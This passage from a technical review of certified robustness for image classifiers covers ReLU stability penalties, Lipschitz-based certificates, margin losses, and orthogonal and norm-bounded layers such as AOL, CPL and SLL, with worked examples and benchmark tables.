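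| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 1,800 s |
| RS loss | 124.5 | 740.97 | over 1,800 s |
| Stability | 101.2 | 12.68 | 492 s |
| Bound width | 99.3 | 8.54 | 470 s |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 99.8 | about 0 | 2.5 s |

The networks in the fourth and last rows have almost the same number of unstable neurons, yet one takes nearly 200 times as long to solve as the other. An unstable neuron adds little solving time if the relaxation is already tight enough for the solver to discard most branches without splitting that neuron. The relaxation-gap penalty alone leaves every neuron unstable but still makes the search at least three times faster. However, it slows training because each step requires solving a linear program. At this depth, training with both penalties took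 about ten times as long as training with neither.

The RS loss had almost no effect here, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it left the largest network with fewer stable neurons than ordinary adversarial training did. The tanh function in its formula may explain this. For a neuron with l = −3 and u = 3, the function is almost flat, so the loss provides practically no gradient. Loose interval bounds could put many neurons of a deep network in this range. Tsay's stability penalty avoids the problem because its slope is the same however far a neuron is from being stable.

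### Does stability remove useful non-linearity?

If every ReLU is stable over a ball, the network is linear there. It can still be non-linear overall, since a ReLU may be active throughout the ball around one image and inactive throughout the ball around another. A change of up to ε per pixel can shift the input of a first-layer neuron by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so that input must be at least this far from zero for every image. For the same weights, the required distance is four times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255, so stability should restrict the network more at the larger radius.

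The CIFAR-10 results of Xiao and colleagues fit this expectation. The last column of the table gives the range that must contain the true robust accuracy. The lower end is the share of images with a proof, and the upper end is the share for which no attack or verifier found a counterexample.

| ℓ∞ radius | RS loss | Unstable ReLUs | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No | 360.0 | 64.64% | 45.53–50.23% |
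| 2/255 | Yes | 234.3 | 61.12% | 45.93–47.79% |
| 8/255 | No | 665.9 | 50.69% | 7.09–31.28% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 54.2 | 40.45% | 20.27–22.74% |

At 8/255, the RS loss nearly tripled certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. It may also have made the network less robust, since accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

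Larger networks seem to lose less accuracy when trained for stability. When Liu and colleagues added their consistency term to adversarial training on MNIST, a network with 0.17 million weights lost 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 21.6 points under attack at radius 0.3. A network with 1.9 million weights lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy and gained a point under attack. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. In Tsay's five-layer networks, the stability penalty reduced average test error by 20% at its lowest weight but made it more than six times as large at a weight 100 times higher.

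Interval-bound training also stabilises neurons, even without a separate penalty. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by adding noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. On MNIST at radius 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. These estimates are lower bounds because sampling can miss neurons that rarely switch. For the certified networks, they were very close to the upper bounds from IBP, so any large undercount would have to be in the EDAC network, and the true reduction could be more than threefold. Training at a larger radius did not always stabilise more neurons.

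Mao and colleagues also measured how many neurons are active on unaltered images. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy. This is evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that IBP training loses accuracy because it switches off too many neurons. At radius 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. The better methods seem to keep neurons active when the task requires it, rather than keeping as many as possible. But on CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

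## Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

When a network's Lipschitz constant is known, its certificates follow directly from the scores it computes anyway. A score function F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if, for any two inputs,

distance between their scores ≤ L × distance between the inputs

### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a change δ shifts the predicted class's score by a and a rival's score by b, so the lead changes by a − b. The whole list of scores can move by at most L‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, and therefore a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)². Under this limit, the lead shrinks most when the predicted score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount. The total loss is √2 × L‖δ‖, so no change shorter than the following radius can alter the prediction:

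certified radius = margin / (L√2)

If a network has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and classifies an image with a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354. Researchers usually test ℓ2 certificates at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The image therefore has a certificate at the first two radii but not at the third, which would require a margin of 0.6.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this general result and a tighter version for networks that end in a linear layer. If the layers before it have constant K and the last layer's weights for classes i and j are wᵢ and wⱼ, the lead of i over j changes by at most K‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ × ‖δ‖. For example, with K = 1 and two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the lead changes by at most 0.89 per unit of distance. The general result gives a bound of 1.79 because it ignores how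 similar the two sets of weights are, so the tighter version doubles the certified radius in this example.

### The product bound

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the product of its layers' constants gives an easy upper bound. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix (the largest singular value), and for a ReLU it is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, corrected some of the published values for other activation functions. For instance, the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, but earlier work had used 1. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times looser.

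The product bound assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples x₁ and divides x₂ by 3, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 9. For ten such pairs, the bound is about 3.5 billion.

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true Lipschitz constant for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. They based the estimate on the largest gradients they could find. Larger gradients may exist, so the real factor could be lower than 40.

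Residual layers, which add a layer's input x to the output of a branch g(x), loosen the bound further. The usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) is 1 plus the constant of g. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this is exact only if the two terms point in the same direction, and vectors in high-dimensional spaces are usually almost perpendicular. They made the branch a single convolution, so that x + g(x) becomes one linear layer, and they estimate that layer's norm directly.

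### Power iteration and spectral normalisation

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix W without a full matrix decomposition. It starts from a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. With each step, u turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm. For example, a layer that triples x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged has spectral norm 3. If u starts with equal parts of both, the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998.

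During training, one round per weight update is enough, because the program keeps u from the previous update and the weights change little between updates. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides W by its estimated norm, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

The estimates approach the true value from below, which is unsafe because an underestimate makes the certified radius too large. Stopping at 2.236 in the example would overstate the radius by 34%. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an error bound for a single random start, but guarantee it only with a probability of about 20%. For the final certificate, they recommend many starts at once or an exact decomposition. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches the norm from above.

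### Local bounds

A certificate for one image needs only the network's Lipschitz constant inside the ball around that image. This local constant can be much smaller than the global one. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the ball contributes nothing to it, so a program can delete that ReLU's weights before computing the spectral norm.

In 2021, Huang and colleagues trained networks with local Lipschitz bounds. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, a network trained this way certifies 60.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255, compared with 60.0% for a network of the same design trained with a global bound. The gain is small for the extra memory and computation needed to store and calculate a separate bound for each image.

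Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved that global bounds need not be worse than local ones. If a network's local bounds certify a finite set of images at radius ε, another function gives those images the same predictions and certifies all of them with its global constant. Two certified images with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, so a border midway between the classes stays more than ε away from every image. The distance to this border, used as a score, has Lipschitz constant 1 and exceeds ε at each image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the product bound will be accurate for it.

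### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

A two-class network can use a single score whose sign decides the class. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value is at most the distance to the decision boundary, so it can serve as a certified radius. This radius equals the distance only if the score has slope 1 all the way from the boundary, and any loss of slope in the network makes it smaller.

When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, backpropagating through a layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. A ReLU shortens the gradient by zeroing the components for inactive units. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a network with ReLUs between weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The same holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each unit separately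 and never decreases.

Limiting each layer's spectral norm to 1 can weaken a ReLU network's certificates. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first layer's weights, (1, −1), have a spectral norm of √2, and so do the second layer's. Scaling both norms down to 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every certificate.

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed instead, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, the activation is known as MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns a pair (a, b) into the larger and the smaller value. It can represent |x| exactly:

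1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), with a spectral norm of 1.
2. MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Anil and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce cones of slope 1 in 128 dimensions, where a perfect score is 1. Three-layer networks scored 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 with full sorting of each layer. With seven layers, ReLU still reached only 0.60 and MaxMin 0.95. However, full sorting is often harder to train.

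### Which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded region. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical approximation result, which requires the networks to have two properties. First, they can pass through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could pass through. Second, if they can compute f and g, they can also compute the larger and the smaller of the two. To do this, two networks placed side by side output f and g, MaxMin sorts the pair, and a last layer selects one value.

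The theorem covers Euclidean distance between inputs, but in the later layers it requires the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to at most 1, rather than limiting each layer's spectral norm. The proof fails for spectral norms because stacking two matrices of norm 1 that act on the same input can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though in experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that networks with limited spectral norms failed to approximate.

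ReLU turns out to be sufficient in residual networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τ × Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, the spectral norm of W is at most 1, and τ lies between 0 and 2. With τ = 2 and a single row of length 1 in W, the layer folds space like a sheet of paper. It leaves points on one side of a flat boundary where they are and reflects the others across it. Folding never moves two points further apart, and it keeps the gradient's length. A fold along the line x₁ = x₂ turns (x₁, x₂) into the larger and the smaller value, so MaxMin is a special case of this layer.

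Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz function. Their first theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce, but puts no limit on the norm of the first layer, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of limiting that norm to 1. A second theorem limits every layer explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, but it requires extra linear layers between the residual ones.

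Their result for several outputs doesn't guarantee that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz. This matters less for classification, because each class can have its own single-output network. The ideal score for a class is the image's distance to the border of that class's region, made negative if the image lies outside it. If an image lies a distance d inside its class's region, that class scores d and every other class scores −d or less. The gap between the top two scores is therefore at least 2d. It can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of distance the image moves, so the certificate covers the full distance d.

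### Training for larger margins

A known Lipschitz constant makes certificates possible, but they may be tiny unless training also enlarges the margins. Ordinary cross-entropy is poorly suited to this. With L = 1, a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2, and the loss is almost linear over such small differences. Its gradient is therefore nearly as large for an image that is already certified as for one that is not.

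The hinge loss penalises only the shortfall:

hinge loss = max(0, √2 × Lε − lead)

Here the lead is measured for the correct class, so it is negative for a misclassified image. A certified image has no effect on training. Training pushes equally hard on every other image, however far it is from being certified.

Tsuzuku and colleagues kept cross-entropy but added an offset of √2 × Lε to every wrong class's score. A certified image still contributes a gradient, which shrinks as its margin grows. Because the loss includes the Lipschitz constant L, training also lowers L. An extremely large ε would make a constant function the best solution. Later versions divide the scores by a temperature T before computing the loss and multiply the result by T. With two classes, this loss approaches the hinge loss as T approaches zero.

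GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class:

extra score = max over rivals i of (score of i + ε × constant of the lead over i)

Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and the difference between them has a Lipschitz constant of √2. At radius 36/255, the extra score is 1.7, which is below 2.0, so the network returns its prediction with a certificate. At 108/255, the extra score is 2.1, which is above 2.0, so the network abstains. The guarantee is a theorem, but researchers later found exploitable errors in the original GloRo program.

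Training uses ordinary cross-entropy in which the extra class is never the right answer. A certified image still produces a fairly strong gradient. When an image is misclassified and its correct class comes second, the extra class's score is based on the correct class's score. Raising the correct class's score then conflicts with lowering the extra class's score, which weakens the gradient where it is most needed. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant with separate loss terms for correct predictions and robust ones.

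Hu and colleagues found another weakness. The extra score depends on a single rival, and that rival keeps changing. Early in training on TinyImageNet, more than 30% of images had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), gives every rival its own offset:

offset for class i = rᵢ × constant of the lead over i

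The number rᵢ is the radius at which the image is currently certified against class i, clipped to between 0 and ε. Training holds rᵢ constant when computing gradients. If class i scores higher than the correct class, the offset is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for that pair, so the network first learns to classify the image. If the correct class leads by less than the certificate requires, the offset makes the two scores equal, so the loss keeps pushing steadily to widen the gap. Once the image is certified at radius ε, the offset stops growing and the push fades.

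EMMA helps more when there are many classes. In a residual network, replacing GloRo's two-term loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 28.8% to 30.3% on TinyImageNet.

### Logit annealing

An earlier remedy for small margins, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the lead from the cross-entropy loss whenever the lead is positive. It rewards certified images for ever larger margins and gives misclassified ones no extra help. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, designed a loss that does the opposite:

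logit annealing loss = −T × (1 − p)^β × ln p

Here p is the probability of the correct class after the loss subtracts an offset from that class's score and divides all the scores by T. The factor (1 − p)^β is close to 1 for an image far from a certificate, which gives that image almost full weight, and close to 0 for an image with a large margin.

The table applies the formulas to two classes with L = 1 and a target radius of 36/255. Each number shows how strongly the loss pushes the lead upwards, with L held fixed. The values of T and β are only illustrative.

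| Loss | Lead −1 (badly misclassified) | Lead 0.1 (correct, not certified) | Lead 0.5 (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset cross-entropy, T = 1 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Offset cross-entropy, T = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GloRo | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| EMMA | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Logit annealing, T = 0.1, β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.0003 |

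Lai and colleagues justify their loss by arguing that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a model can fit random labels. Their bound is too loose to support this argument for CIFAR-10. With L = 1, a required margin of 0.2 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds 100 for typical images, while the quantity it limits cannot exceed 1.

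The experiments are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied more with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080), which fits the idea that the regularisation uses capacity on images that are already safe.

Training that puts less weight on images the network already certifies can lower certified accuracy at large radii. When Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to the smaller version of BRONet, their network of orthogonal layers, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255 but fell from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose slightly at both radii.

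## Orthogonal and norm-bounded layers

Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value of each weight matrix at 1. The others may be much smaller, and the layer then shrinks most of the differences between images, which leaves less margin to certify. An orthogonal layer avoids this loss because all its singular values are 1. Its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs satisfies WWᵀ = I instead. It drops some directions and preserves lengths in the rest.)

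### Where to impose the constraint

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they put the constraint in the loss, the weights or the optimiser. Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = β/2 × (sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I)

The orthogonality penalty is zero only when the weight matrix is orthogonal. But training also adjusts the weights to reduce the classification loss, so the final matrix is usually only approximately orthogonal. The layer's Lipschitz constant may then be slightly above 1, and a certificate that assumes it is 1 would be invalid.

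Most later methods compute W from a matrix V of free parameters, using a fixed formula that turns every usable V into a valid W. Gradient descent can therefore update V without constraints. Each training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it, but after training, most methods can compute W once and store it.

An optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal without such a formula in the network. It starts from an orthogonal W, removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, and multiplies W by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. *LipNeXt* (2026), an architecture trained this way, replaces convolutions with shifts of the image.

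### Formulas for orthogonal matrices

The table lists the main formulas for fully connected layers. In the exponential and Cayley rows, A stands for V − Vᵀ.

| Method | W computed from V | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Björck | repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), starting from V | matrix products |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | iterative inverse square root |
| Cholesky | V(Lᵀ)⁻¹, with L lower triangular and LLᵀ = VᵀV | one factorisation, one triangular solve |
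| Exponential | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … | powers of A |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | matrix inverse |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | inverse of a smaller matrix |

The amount of computation generally grows with the cube of the layer's width. A Björck step changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Programs first scale V so that no singular value exceeds 1, which keeps the iteration from diverging. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023) reports that three steps are often enough during training, but the final network needs more, for example 15. One Björck step is exactly a gradient step of size ½ on the Parseval penalty with β = ½.

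LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes the orthogonal matrix closest to V, and Björck's iteration converges to the same matrix. If V has two columns of length 1 that are 60° apart, LOT turns each outwards by 15°, while the Cholesky formula leaves the first in place and turns the second by 30°. The Cholesky formula needs no iteration, and *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard numerical libraries have highly optimised routines for it.

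The exponential and Cayley formulas both rely on Aᵀ = −A. For the exponential, the transpose of W = exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. With two inputs, A contains a single free number a. The exponential rotates the plane by a radians, while the Cayley transform rotates it in the opposite direction by 2 arctan(a), which is always below 180°. More generally, as Luo and colleagues point out, the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. This limitation is probably mild, because the transform can come arbitrarily close to a half turn.

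BRO (block reflector orthogonal) layers, which Lai and colleagues used in BRONet, reverse every direction spanned by the columns of V and leave all perpendicular directions unchanged. This reflection preserves length, and applying it twice restores the input. V must have fewer columns than rows, since any invertible square V would make the weight matrix W = −I.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution is also a matrix multiplication. A 32-by-32 image with 64 channels contains 65,536 numbers, so the full matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. A 3-by-3 kernel defines all of them with 36,864 weights.

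Making the kernel itself orthogonal isn't enough, because neighbouring patches overlap. Take a convolution along a single row of pixels with one channel:

output at pixel i = 0.6 × (pixel i) + 0.8 × (pixel i + 1)

The kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean norm 1, but the convolution can stretch an input by 40%. If all the pixels are equal, it multiplies each of them by 1.4.

The Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution acts on each wave separately and mixes only the channels. In the example with one channel, it multiplies each wave by a single number, which is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for a constant image and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for pixels that alternate between 1 and −1. The multipliers for all other waves have absolute values between 0.2 and 1.4, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.4.

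With c channels, the convolution multiplies by a c-by-c complex matrix at each frequency instead of a single number. The Fourier transform preserves lengths when properly scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of these matrices are unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels, a program can work with 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of the full convolution matrix, and symmetry roughly halves that number. Convolutional versions of Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas to each of these smaller matrices.

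The resulting kernels generally cover the whole image. Applying them in frequency space takes less computation, but requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training.

BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation) instead combines simple convolutions that each preserve length, such as one that keeps half the channels in place and shifts the rest by one pixel. It builds a k-by-k kernel from 2k − 1 matrices, which it makes orthogonal with Björck's iteration. After training, the result can be stored as an ordinary kernel.

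SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) applies the exponential formula to a convolution, so each higher power of A is computed by applying the same convolution once more. It first limits the convolution's spectral norm to 1, so the term with power n can stretch an input by a factor of at most 1/n!, and the series converges quickly. SOC uses 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards. It recomputes these terms for every image, so inference is slow.

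### AOL: a bound instead of exact orthogonality

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoided orthogonalisation altogether. Their AOL layer divides each column of V by a number computed directly from VᵀV:

divisor for column i = square root of (sum over j of |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ)

The proof that the resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz is short. Let M = VᵀV, let v be any input vector, and let w be v with each entry divided by the corresponding divisor. The squared length of the output is the sum of Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ² and M is symmetric, this sum is at most

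sum over i of (sum over j of |Mᵢⱼ|) × wᵢ²

The bracket is the square of the divisor for column i, so the whole expression equals the squared length of v.

For the two columns 60° apart,

VᵀV = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The eigenvalues of VᵀV, which are the squared singular values of V, are 1.5 and 0.5. Each row of VᵀV adds up to 1.5, so AOL divides both columns of V by √1.5. The squared singular values become 1 and 1/3. The rescaled layer preserves the length of inputs along (1, 1) but shrinks inputs along (1, −1) to 58% of their length.

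Spectral normalisation would give the same result here. If the columns are perpendicular but have lengths 3 and 1, AOL does better because it scales both to length 1, whereas spectral normalisation shrinks the shorter one to 1/3. AOL can also do worse. For three columns of length 1 at angles of −60°, 0° and 60°, every row of |VᵀV| sums to 2 but the largest eigenvalue of VᵀV is only 1.5, so AOL shrinks every input by at least 13%.

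Training pushes AOL layers toward orthogonality, although nothing forces them to be orthogonal. Prach and Lampert explain that non-orthogonal matrices produce a smaller range of outputs and therefore a higher loss. *LipNeXt* also reports that AOL layers end training nearly orthogonal, as do CPL and SLL layers, which have a skip connection.

For convolutions, AOL computes its divisors by convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation depends on the kernel size but not the image size, and the scaled kernel runs as fast as an ordinary one.

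### CPL and its Jacobian

The convex potential layer (CPL) comes from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). It subtracts a correction from its input:

CPL(x) = x − (2/‖V‖²) × V ReLU(Vᵀx + b)

Here ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of V. Apart from notation, this is the residual layer of Murari and colleagues with τ = 2. The correction is the gradient of a convex function, so the layer takes one gradient-descent step on that function, using the largest step size guaranteed not to move any two points further apart.

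Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, gives a direct proof. Let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. Wherever no ReLU is exactly at its threshold,

J = I − (2/‖V‖²) × V S Vᵀ

1. For any vector u of length 1, uᵀVSVᵀu is the sum of the squared entries of Vᵀu that belong to active ReLUs.
2. This sum is at least 0 and at most ‖V‖², so all eigenvalues of VSVᵀ lie in that range.
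3. The eigenvalues of J therefore lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1.
4. J is symmetric, so its spectral norm is its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is at most 1.

The layer is continuous and piecewise linear. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many pieces, and none of them stretches its part of the line, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

### One condition for several layers

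Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived several of these layers from one condition. It asks for a diagonal matrix T with positive entries such that

VᵀV ⪯ T

The symbol ⪯ means that T − VᵀV is positive semidefinite, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Any such T gives two 1-Lipschitz layers:

linear layer: V T^(−1/2) x + b

residual layer: x − 2V T⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b)

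The condition means that V T^(−1/2) has a spectral norm of at most 1, so the linear layer is 1-Lipschitz. For the residual layer, the CPL proof still works with V T⁻¹ S Vᵀ in place of V S Vᵀ/‖V‖², because the eigenvalues again lie between 0 and 1. Different choices of T produce different layers.

| T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖V‖² × I | spectral normalisation | CPL |
| I, with VᵀV = I enforced | orthogonal layer | residual orthogonal layer |
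| row sums of \|VᵀV\| | AOL | SLL with equal weights |
| row sums of \|VᵀV\|ᵢⱼ × qⱼ/qᵢ | weighted AOL | SLL |

The row sums satisfy the condition because of Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

Araujo and colleagues introduced the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) and expected its trainable positive weights qᵢ to make the network more expressive. Prach and colleagues showed that they don't, because multiplying each column of V and each bias by the corresponding qᵢ gives an SLL with equal weights that computes the same function. Any benefit from the weights must therefore come from how they affect training.

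The theorem for residual layers requires an activation that acts on each unit separately and has a slope between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover layers that use MaxMin in place of the internal ReLU.

The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, places a ReLU between two linear maps and limits them jointly:

√2 × Aᵀ Ψ ReLU(√2 × Ψ⁻¹ B x + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

Here A and B come from a Cayley transform, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. With a single unit, A and B are numbers whose squares add up to 1. The slope of the layer is then 2AB or zero, and 2AB can't exceed A² + B² = 1. The map before the ReLU may stretch distances by up to √2, as long as the map after it shrinks them enough to keep the whole layer's slope at or below 1.

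Prach and colleagues had difficulty training Sandwich layers. In a small network, the gradient was about 0.18 at the last layer but 0.0000003 at the first, so they left Sandwich layers out of their main comparison.

### Memory, speed and certified accuracy

Prach and colleagues compared seven convolutional layers, using the same architecture, loss and optimiser for each. Each network trained for 24 hours on one A100 graphics card, so networks with faster layers made more passes over the data. The next table gives the leading terms for the extra computation and memory that each layer needs to process its weights during training. In it, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width, s the image width and t the number of inner iterations.

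| Layer | Work on the weights | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | c³k⁴ | 5c²k² |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | c²kt + c²k³ |
| Cayley | s²c³ | 1.5s²c² |
| LOT | 4s²c³t | 4s²c²t |
| SOC | c²k²t | c²k² |
| CPL | s²c²k² | c²k² + s²c |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | 5c²k² |

Working at every frequency takes a lot of memory. For a 3-by-3 kernel on a 32-by-32 image, it takes about 170 times as much memory as the kernel itself in Cayley, and about 4,500 times as much in LOT with its usual ten iterations. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory.

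SOC and CPL require little computation for their weights but more for each image. CPL and SLL apply two convolutions per layer, and SOC applies five during training. AOL and BCOP have no overhead after training.

The table below shows how many epochs a network with each type of layer completed in two hours of training on CIFAR-10. The networks have about 25 million weights (fewer for BCOP). The accuracies come from the 24-hour runs and are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. For each dataset, the table gives the accuracies of the network size with the highest certified accuracy.

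| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10, clean / certified | CIFAR-100, certified | TinyImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 76.9% / 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| CPL | 522 | 76.8% / 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| LOT | 11 | 76.6% / 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SLL | 353 | 75.3% / 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| AOL | 367 | 73.7% / 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | 94 | 74.6% / 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
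| Cayley | 70 | 74.2% / 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |

Exact orthogonality doesn't seem to determine a layer's CIFAR-10 ranking. SOC and Cayley both aim for it but rank at opposite ends, and CPL comes second without it. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the trained network has to be fast. CPL was sensitive to its initial weights, and some long runs failed with numerical errors.

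The time limit favours fast layers. LOT did best with 6 million weights. With 25 million, it completed far fewer epochs and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost 6 points lower. The learning-rate search also used two-hour runs, which gave the larger LOT network only 11 epochs per trial. The ranking could change with more computing time.

How the layers compare could also change at larger radii. In published results for much bigger networks, AOL and CPL certify almost the same share of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 (64.0% and 64.4%), but at 108/255 AOL certifies 49.0% and CPL only 33.0%. The layers may not be responsible for this gap, because the AOL network was trained with a margin loss and the CPL network with ordinary cross-entropy.

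### Orthogonium and errors in the code

Many of these layers originally supported only basic convolutions. Orthogonium, a software library by Boissin and colleagues, gives them a common interface and adds features that modern networks use. Its default layer extends BCOP to strided convolutions, which shrink the image by moving the kernel several pixels at a time. It also supports grouped, dilated and transposed convolutions. On ImageNet, training takes at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

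Orthogonium also modifies some existing layers. Its version of SOC combines the terms of the exponential series into one kernel after each weight update, instead of applying them one by one to every image. This saves memory, but the combined kernel is larger, which limits the speed gain. The library replaces batch normalisation, which can stretch distances when it rescales values, with a version that only subtracts the mean. Its skip connections average the two branches instead of adding them.

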